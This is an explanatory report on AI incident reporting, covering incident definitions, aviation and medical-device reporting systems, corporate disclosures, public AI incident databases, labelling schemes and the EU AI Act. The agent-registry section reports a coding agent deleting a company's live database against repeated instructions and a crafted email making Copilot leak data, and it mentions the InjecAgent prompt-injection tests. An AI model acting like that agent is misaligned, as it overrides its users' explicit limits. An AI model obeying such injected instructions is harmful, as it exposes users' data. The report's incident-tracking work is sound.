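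Some database entries do not describe single events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six were about individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were what the researchers call composite narratives, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Under the current guide, editors start from the presumption that aggregate claims and failures that occur only in testing are not incidents, so an editor today might file some of these entries as issues.

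Allmendinger and colleagues treat a continuing episode as one incident, so they can include some harms to whole groups. One of their examples is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. It can be recorded as an incident because the change had a date and the outlets could measure their losses. A slow decline over five years and dozens of small algorithm changes would be much harder to record.

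Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too widespread, diffuse or private for incident reports to capture, and that tracking them requires surveys or data from the companies that run the systems. This seems right. For the hiring tool, a yearly table of applicants and shortlisted candidates by sex would show more than any number of incident reports, and it would be needed however an incident is defined.

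### The case for a broad definition

Broad definitions suit a technology whose failures are hard to predict, because researchers can remove irrelevant records later but cannot recover events that nobody recorded. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) recounts the other words he considered when he started the AI Incident Database. "Accident" and "failure" left out intended harms, "hazard" did not describe an event, and "crash" was too specific. He chose "incident" because it covered everything he wanted to collect. Wei and Heim also prefer a broad working definition, which they think will capture most events of interest, although they do not claim it is usable as it stands.

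The main objection is volume. People can use AI for almost any crime, and McGregor himself warns that cases of misuse are "approaching an infinity". If half of all fraudsters use a chatbot to write their emails, a database that includes every such fraud becomes a poor copy of police crime statistics. Removing irrelevant records later works only if someone has labelled them well, and labelling each one takes time.

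McGregor proposes keeping the broad term and specifying the type, such as an AI security incident, an AI safety incident or an AI misuse incident. A database could then include the cases of the police officer and the late-braking car without counting them in the same total. Editors would still have as many cases to read, so a database may have to sample the most common kinds of misuse instead of recording every case.

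### The case for a narrow definition

A company that could be fined for failing to report needs to know what to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) criticises the OECD's definition of a serious hazard for leaving this unclear. An AI company's incident responders may not know whether an event "could plausibly" threaten, say, a country's water supply, especially if no expert on water systems is on call. Two careful employees could disagree, and how much a company reports might depend on how cautious it is. Actual harm is easier to recognise, which is a good reason for a legal reporting duty to cover it first.

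But a duty that applies only after harm has occurred comes too late for the worst risks. The same paper notes that other security-critical sectors count precursors to harm as incidents. It proposes a more explicit procedure for deciding which events qualify, though it says companies would still find some cases difficult. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone.

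The case for a narrow definition rests on clarity, but a definition can be clear without requiring harm. For example, a rule for driverless cars could require a report whenever a car brakes above a set force within two metres of a pedestrian. The company could detect these events automatically, and nobody would have to decide whether an injury had been plausible. But such a rule covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so a regulator relying on it would also need a channel for reports that fit no category.

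## The case for sharing records of failures and near misses

Organisations that use similar systems tend to make similar mistakes, so a record of one organisation's failure could help another avoid the same mistake. Including near misses makes these records more useful, because near misses happen far more often than accidents and can have the same causes. Supporters of incident reporting also argue that organisations will not share enough on their own, because the one that reports a failure faces embarrassment and legal risk while its competitors get much of the benefit.

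Aviation provides the classic example. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots elsewhere.

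A warning would probably have saved Flight 514, because both crews flew the same approach under the same procedures, and a pilot who read it would have known what to do differently. AI companies have less in common. Wei and Heim point out that aviation incidents stay within one industry, while general-purpose AI can cause harm in many. A hospital that reads about a bank's misleading chatbot may not know what to change in its own systems.

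Many AI products are built on the same models, so if one hospital finds that a model confuses two drug names, every clinic whose software uses that model has a reason to check for the same error. Clinics can only do this if the record identifies the model and its version, which a news report may not do.

Even a well-known failure can recur. When lawyers first filed AI-invented citations in 2023, newspapers covered it widely, but other lawyers have kept doing it. A shared record helps only if the right people read it and change how they work.

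### How pilots report their own mistakes

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked the space agency NASA to run a reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can use it to report a mistake or a hazard. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens to a report:

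1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A detachable strip, or its electronic equivalent, carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
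4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can act on it.

NASA also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database of reports without names.

The receipt gives pilots a personal reason to report. The FAA does not see their reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The FAA can still learn about a violation from another source and find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot can prove that they reported the event to NASA within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

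A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some penalties if they report an incident. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose one for AI. It would cover companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. In aviation, pilots report to protect their own licences. An AI engineer usually has no licence to lose and may fear their employer more than a regulator, so protecting only the company would do little for them.

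A safe harbour against regulators also does not stop private lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. They also warn that firms expecting lawsuits may write less down, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

Lawmakers could keep the report out of court and let victims sue using other evidence. This would work for a patient who can obtain their medical file, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may have no other evidence. Confidentiality suits near misses better than serious harm, because a near miss usually leaves nobody with a claim for damages.

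### Whether aviation reports prevent accidents

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. NASA also says the reports played a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight, and contributed to early work on the system that warns pilots of possible collisions.

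This is good evidence that the reports led to changes, but it does not show how many accidents those changes prevented, a number NASA calls unknowable. In an essay for the AI Incident Database, McGregor credits aviation's safety to the industry's commitment to learning from every failure. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the reports.

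Voluntary reports cannot measure safety directly. NASA warns that they are not a random sample, so an airport with twice as many reports may simply have pilots who report more. Removing identifying details also makes a report harder to verify.

Copying the design of ASRS is not enough to make a reporting system succeed. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but according to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. They attribute part of ASRS's success to the FAA's decision to involve the aviation industry early. They doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

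Collecting reports is also much easier than learning from them. At NASA, a safety analyst screens every report. If screening each report took half an hour, 10,000 reports a month would keep about 30 people busy full-time. Language models could do much of the sorting, but someone would still have to investigate what happened, and Wei and Heim found no agreed methods for investigating AI incidents.

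Investigation can uncover harms that reports alone miss, as it has in medicine. In 1998 academic researchers began a project called RADAR to look into suspected side effects of drugs. They investigated individual cases themselves instead of relying on the reports that happened to arrive. Gailmard and colleagues report that the project identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed. Its findings led to new warnings on drug labels.

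### How much near misses reveal

Near misses seem to be far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At 300 to one, an organisation with one accident a year would have about six near misses a week to learn from.

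Near misses sometimes have the same causes as accidents. The near miss before Flight 514 had exactly the same cause as the crash, and Wei and Heim cite research indicating that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. But frequent, mild errors can be poor predictors of rare disasters. A thousand reports of a chatbot giving wrong opening hours provide almost no evidence about whether it would help someone build a weapon. If an organisation judged its safety by the total number of near misses, it could fix the opening hours and lower the total without reducing the risk of the worst outcome. It would do better to group near misses by cause and by how bad the result could have been.

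AI near misses are also harder to notice. A pilot who clears a mountain by a few metres probably knows it, but someone who ignores a chatbot's advice to mix two medicines may never learn that the mixture was dangerous. When people notice a fault, they often tell the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For an AI product, many reports will therefore go to the company that runs the app, which may not have trained the model.

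### Medical devices and the choices behind a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that shape a reporting system. The table compares ASRS and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system for medical devices on these choices.

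| Design choice | ASRS | FDA device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Finding unsafe products and acting against them |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Mostly manufacturers, to the regulator |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger went: from hazard to harm | Mainly hazards and near misses | Mainly serious harm and malfunctions |
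| Enforcement: voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals; voluntary for doctors and patients |
| Anonymity: open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open about the manufacturer |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, newsletters and a public database | Possible recalls and a public database |

The FDA's system is weaker as a way to learn from failures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the agency's central database come from device manufacturers, which are legally required to file them. Manufacturers know their products well, but they have good reason to say as little as possible in a report that could support a lawsuit. Doctors and patients may see a failure first but do not have to report it, and Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary reporting often misses events or leaves out information.

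The number of reports can also mislead if nobody knows how many people were exposed, as with the delayed hospital patients earlier. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of exposure figures as an unsolved problem for AI reporting. ASRS also lacks complete exposure figures, but this matters less because NASA mainly uses the reports to find hazards, not to rank products.

The FDA has an advantage over NASA because it can take a dangerous product off the market, while NASA can only alert someone else. According to Wei and Heim, few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. Regulators therefore tend to run the mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers are better placed to run voluntary ones.

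The nine industries also differ in how widely they collect reports. Pesticides can harm farm workers, people who live near fields and people who eat the crops, so US reporting involves doctors, poison control centres, state governments and several federal agencies. Wei and Heim think AI may need a similarly wide network, because no single group sees all the harm. Independent databases currently collect AI incidents. Eight of the nine industries have some other kind of reporting system.

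Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting. Their comparison is therefore a good guide to designing a reporting system, but it cannot show whether such a system makes an industry safer. They did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to disclose bad news if it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in these disclosures. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307. The researchers then searched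 each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the 12 months after each incident.

| Most specific disclosure they found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the four specific disclosures involved large sums. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. Companies disclosed none of the sample's 57 generative AI errors, either directly or through a legal consequence.

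The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in the incident in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching rise in disclosures of actual incidents, so the growing number of warnings is a poor measure of openness.

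A careless search is unlikely to explain the small number of disclosures. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing they had missed. A second person disagreed with their classification of all three legal consequences, but resolving those cases differently would still leave five to seven informative disclosures out of 307.

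The incidents were already public, and most probably had little effect on the companies' finances, so these results do not show that the companies hid anything or broke the law. A chatbot error that costs Alphabet almost nothing may not matter to its shareholders, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital that uses the same model. Securities law cannot replace incident reporting, because it selects events by their importance to investors rather than by what other organisations could learn from them.

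The study also provides little evidence about incidents that companies kept out of the news, since it started from a database built on press reports. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and concluded that AI developers and users reported too few of them, but it also relied on incidents that had come to light. To measure how much companies withhold, an auditor would have to compare their internal records with what they disclosed. Until someone does this, the strongest reason to expect too little disclosure is that reporting burdens companies while benefiting others.

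### Combining three kinds of reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for CSET, proposes that governments combine three kinds of reporting. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires certain organisations to report certain events. Voluntary reporting lets people and organisations report events that the law does not cover, usually to a government agency or professional body. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups, and supplies most of the contents of public AI incident databases.

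In the earlier example of a hospital system that rates how urgently patients need a doctor, the provider might have to report a death. A nurse who caught a dangerous error in time could report it voluntarily. A patient who had waited for hours could report the delay even if the hospital had not noticed anything wrong. Each might know about an event the other two had missed.

Dixon and Frase also want agencies to collect the same basic information about every incident, so that analysts can combine the records. Without a shared standard, US cybersecurity reporting has become fragmented. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. For the most serious AI incidents, Dixon and Frase propose an independent investigation board like the one for US transport accidents, and suggest exploring automatic recorders similar to those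 in aircraft.

Evidence against relying on voluntary reports comes from hospitals in New York State. Between 1998 and 2003, the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 harmful events, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Some of this gap may exist because the voluntary system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. Even so, a 63-fold difference suggests that many hospitals do not report serious events unless they have to.

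The evidence that New York's system made patients safer is weaker. The state used its records to write new procedures in 2001, and operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, a drop of eight could easily be due to chance.

Data breach laws provide better evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves also stole the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. But companies may have improved their security because they feared exposure, in which case the benefit came from accountability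 rather than learning from one another's failures.

The encryption loophole also shows how much the exact wording of a reporting duty matters. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a short, clear list of severe events that companies must report and leaving less serious ones to voluntary reports. This would keep the first version of a mandatory system manageable, but most near misses would be recorded only if someone chose to report them.

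Deciding who may read the reports is harder because some could help attackers. A description of how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards is useful to other developers whose models may have the same weakness, but also to anyone who wants to repeat the attack. Software companies often deal with this by fixing a flaw before anyone publishes the details. Wei and Heim note that developers cannot fix unsafe behaviour in an AI model as easily, because it appears only some of the time and is hard to remove. If developers waited for a complete fix, the details might never be published.

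Reports of attacks need a more restricted channel than reports of ordinary errors, because the details could help other attackers. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs a site where companies can report attacks on AI systems confidentially, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Developers whose systems have the same weakness could get the technical details there, while the public would learn only what kind of system was attacked and what harm followed. Most errors don't need this secrecy. If a hospital's system underrates chest pain in older women, publishing the details would give an attacker very little and would show every other hospital with the same system what to check.

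## How public AI incident databases are built

Public AI incident databases draw on published sources, such as news stories, court filings and company statements. They differ mainly in how they turn these sources into records. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository rely mostly on people, while the OECD's monitor relies mostly on software.

### One news story in the AI Incident Database

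On 2 September 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that prosecutors in Taipei had indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The ring had allegedly used voice cloning to take at least NT$900 million (US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. By mid-November, the story was in the AI Incident Database as Incident 1824. The guide by Atherton and McGregor describes the steps from news report to database entry.

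Anyone can submit a story through a web form. The form asks for the story's web address, title, author, date and full text, and whether it describes an incident or an "issue", the database's term for a danger that has not yet led to an incident. Editors may remove advertisements and menus but may not reword the story, because it serves as evidence.

An editor then asks five questions:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
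- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The Taiwanese case passes most of this test easily. Causation is harder to establish, because romance scams are much older than voice cloning. The editors evidently decided that the ring could not have defrauded these people in much the same way without the software, although 57 people might have defrauded many victims by telephone without it.

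Before creating a record, the editor checks whether the event already has one. In the AI Incident Database, a report is a single source, and an incident is the editors' summary of an event, with one or more reports attached. *Report 1301*, for example, is one of 26 reports on Incident 72, in which Facebook mistranslated a man's greeting. If a court convicts members of the Taiwanese ring, editors should add the news to Incident 1824 as another report rather than create a new incident.

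The editors also recorded more than 20,000 alleged frauds as a single incident. The guide allows this when a source describes one operation with the same people, tools and aims. A victim's case could still get its own record if, for example, it had a separate date and separate consequences. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

Some events repeat an earlier one so closely that a full new record adds little. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues proposed calling a separate event a variant if it involves the same system, much the same cause and much the same harm as the earlier one. Similar events that involve different systems are not variants. In March 2026 a delivery robot from Serve Robotics and another from Coco crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The database lists the crashes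 as two incidents because they involved different companies' robots.

Next, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. In the title of Incident 1824, the ring "allegedly" used "voice-changing software". The news agency wrote of voice cloning, but the editor probably changed the term because the guide reserves it for imitations of a particular person's voice. The incident's date should be the date of the first known fraud, which may go back to 2022, not the date of the indictment.

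Finally, the editor fills in four fields that let researchers find the record.

| Field | What belongs in it | Incident 1824 under the guide's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever built or supplied the AI | The software's maker, but only if a source names it |
| Deployer | Whoever chose or used the AI | The ring, and the general class "scammers" |
| Harmed parties | Whoever suffered the harm, or nearly did | Scam victims as a group, without private individuals' names |
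| Implicated systems | The technology involved | The product, if known, and a general type such as synthetic voice generation |

Pairing a specific name with a general class lets researchers search for a single company or for all scams. Editors are not allowed to guess the developer from a product's popularity. This rule protects companies from false accusations, but it also causes searches for a company's name to miss cases in which nobody identified its product.

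The Taiwanese story took about ten weeks to reach the database. The editors also search for old cases, so some records are added years late. Of the 148 incidents they added from May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around its election and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

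### Automatic collection, hand curation and relabelling

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* takes news from a service called Event Registry and groups articles about the same event. AI then summarizes and labels each event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard. The monitor began in 2023 and listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, more than ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database.

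Automation makes the monitor fast but also produces some odd records. The monitor classed six of nine entries dated 2 December 2026 as hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes. A speech about a danger hardly fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, and an editor following Atherton and McGregor's guide would not have recorded either speech as an incident. The AI-written explanations at least make such decisions easy to check.

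AIAAIC's editors select and describe cases by hand, according to Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They draw on public sources and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, accept submissions from the public. The repository covers "controversies" as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI. This makes it useful to someone studying, for example, a disputed welfare formula that doesn't use AI, but a total of its entries would not be a count of AI incidents.

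The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* relabels records from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own, so it has all the same gaps. According to the repository, a company called Arcola AI runs the language model that assigns the labels. One version of the tracker put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk tier, and another put 26% there. New incidents may explain part of the difference, but so may changes in how the model applied the labels.

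*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the tracker's totals for March 2026 as 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident.

| Database | Size | Sources | How it adds records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1828 by mid-November 2026 | News, official documents, company statements | Public submissions and editors' searches |
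| OECD monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | News articles | Software finds, groups and labels them |
| AIAAIC | – | Public sources | Editors select cases by hand |
| MIT tracker | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 | AI Incident Database | A language model relabels existing records |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records by 5 September 2026 | 17 kinds of source, including other databases | A curator labels them and a second person checks |

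The AI Incident Database probably contains slightly fewer than 1,828 incidents, because editors retire an incident number when they merge duplicates.

The databases also differ in the languages they cover. The AI Incident Database accepts foreign-language sources, such as a Japanese city's notice about a self-driving bus that hit a wall, and shows them in translation. Its website has Spanish and Japanese versions. The OECD's monitor publishes English summaries of events in countries including Egypt, Greece and South Korea. Kumar and colleagues searched only in English and relied on the AI Incident Database's summaries for some events elsewhere.

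### A registry for failures of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email, instead of only answering questions. When an agent fails, an engineer needs to know what it had permission to do and what triggered the failure. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because general databases do not consistently record these details. They collected 602 candidate records, merged duplicates and kept 487, each with a quotation from its source.

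Every record in the registry has fields for the kind of agent, how independently it acted, what triggered the event and whether anyone suffered real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The registry lists this event as causing real harm and involving no attacker. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classes that event as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

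| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184 (38%)** |

The 38% depends on which incidents are published, so it does not measure how often agents do harm, or even how often their failures do. If security researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the figure would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted.

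A database can require a field even when its sources lack the information to fill it. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not include whether safeguards worked. The field for the agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in all of them. Companies have these details in their logs, so a better form will not help much unless they share them. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

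### One incident under three labelling schemes

Three schemes for labelling incidents recur across these databases. CSET's is used to describe the harm, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme is used to identify technical causes, and MIT's has one set of labels for causes and another for kinds of risk. In Incident 72, for example, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him by mistake. CSET's scheme would be used to describe the harm to the man, GMF to identify the technical cause of the mistranslation, and MIT's to label both the cause and the kind of risk.

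| Scheme | What it asks | Labels for Incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Who suffered what harm, and does it link directly to an AI system's behaviour? | The man, his arrest, Facebook's translation system, and the false translation as the link |
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work and why did it fail? | Translation; neural network and distributional learning; distributional bias and limited training data |
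| MIT, causes | Did a person or an AI cause the harm, was it intentional, and did it happen before or after release? | AI, unintentional, after release |
| MIT, domains | Which of seven kinds of risk was it? | AI system failures and limitations, or perhaps discrimination |

The GMF labels come from Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The other labels are based on the schemes' definitions, and another person could choose different ones.

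CSET's scheme also separates tangible harm, which must involve an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The arrest was observable, but the wrong done to the man was mainly a violation of his rights, which suggests intangible harm. Two careful people could disagree about this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced such disagreements but did not remove them.

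The GMF scheme has to deal with a different problem, because news reports rarely explain why software failed. Pittaras and McGregor therefore proceed in steps:

1. The labeller reads the system's goal from the news reports. Here it is translation.
2. The labeller looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, to see what technology they involved.
3. With the help of experts, the labeller infers the likely method. One report said that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks.
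4. The labeller infers the likely cause. Another report said that machines struggle with the many dialects of Arabic, which suggests that the system had too little training data.

Each label is either "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as almost certainly true and "potential" as probably true. For Incident 72, there is strong evidence that the system used a neural network, while limited training data is a reasonable guess. In the scheme's first trials, labellers used the two terms about equally often. Labellers consult earlier labels when they choose new ones, so if someone wrongly marks a guess as "known", later labellers may repeat it for similar incidents, and the repetition will look like evidence.

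Assigning MIT's domain labels involves a different choice. The Facebook incident belongs with system failures if the system was simply bad at translation, but discrimination also fits if it was worse for Arabic speakers than for others. Someone who counts only one domain could miss half the cases they want.

None of these schemes covers the whole AI Incident Database. By 2024, labellers had applied CSET's scheme to 214 of the more than 750 incidents and GMF to 188. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that still no scheme covered the full database. MIT's tracker comes closest. Its charts cover the full dataset, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, but a language model assigned the labels, and they appear on MIT's own website.

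This limits what readers can learn from the more careful, human labels. The GMF page lists only 18 incidents known to involve a chatbot, compared with 37 for autonomous driving. A company about to release a chatbot would learn more by searching the news reports.

### What the editors have learned

Paeth and colleagues group their hardest cases under four problems. One is that some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody outside knows exactly when the faulty part entered the system, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since some children went into foster care. An editor still has to pick a date and decide whether the harm to thousands of families counts as one incident or thousands.

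The second problem is repetition. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same error thousands of times, and variants help editors handle these repeats. But investigators sometimes describe a group of car crashes without enough detail to tell them apart, so an editor cannot create a separate record for each crash. Paeth and colleagues suggest that specialised databases could handle some common types of incident better, as one already does for political deepfakes.

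Harm to society is harder to record because there may be no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. No viewer was clearly worse off, but the editors included the incident because of the danger to society. Under the stricter 2026 guide, an editor might file it as an issue rather than an incident.

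The fourth problem is uncertainty, which more disclosure can only partly solve. A company may withhold facts from the public, such as which version of a model it was using. Other facts are lost because nobody kept the logs. It may also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a mandatory reporting system will have missing information, so editors should record their doubts instead of waiting for certainty. The GMF labels do this explicitly. The main records use words such as "reportedly", which readers notice but are much harder to analyze statistically.

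### McGregor's advice to companies and governments

In June 2026, McGregor wrote that companies and governments had not built their own databases and shared the records as he had hoped. He blames much of companies' reluctance on fear of product liability lawsuits. He points to a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

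He therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. After a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, its developers might receive a new test for drug interactions but no written account of the patient who was hurt. This could make the company's product safer, but it would not warn competitors whose products have the same fault, which was the database's original purpose. It could also leave the patient with less evidence.

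McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label the data clearly as AI security data. Governments already coordinate lists of software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that these lists help them. Records of harmful products meet more political resistance. Starting with security is realistic, but it would leave out cases with no attacker, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. McGregor wants governments to add these cases once they have the staff and experience, though there is no guarantee that they will.

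### Who uses the records

McGregor reports that the *Guardian* relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis for a story about deepfake fraud on an "industrial scale". He also writes that the database helped lay the foundations of the OECD's common reporting framework, which prompted work on incident standards at ISO and the European standards body ETSI.

Chincholikar and Chawla compared the records with companies' disclosures to investors, and Mengesha and colleagues searched them for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm. Students at George Washington University mapped the connections between the organisations in the records, according to the AI Incident Database's blog. Teachers have used the database in class to make students aware of AI's harms. Krawczyk and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company Orange, reviewed it as a source of intelligence about attacks on AI. They valued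 its real cases but found that editors had filled in the optional labels inconsistently.

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to look for gaps in safety tests. They examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as the deleted database at Replit. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's files by itself. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a test is missing, so this use of the records does not require knowing how common such failures are.

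Companies that changed a product because of a public record are harder to find. The AI Incident Database has a checklist tool that retrieves past incidents involving similar goals, methods and failures, which a product team could consult before a release. McGregor writes that the database's work has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems, but he does not name any of those systems.

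## Duties to report harm from AI systems in use

Public databases mostly contain what journalists, courts and companies have already revealed. A legal duty to report can bring out more, because the company behind a system has to tell an authority what happened even if no one else has noticed. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act creates such a duty for high-risk systems. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a separate rule.

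### The four harms

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident is serious if a malfunction of an AI system, or another event involving one, "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
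- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require providers to report near misses. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. If the system ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and a dispatcher notices in time, the provider does not have to report it, even if the same fault has appeared forty times.

Several words in the definition are vague, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies have widely criticised them. The European Commission wrote its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) to clarify them. With it, the Commission published a reporting template to standardise what providers tell the authorities (European Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*).

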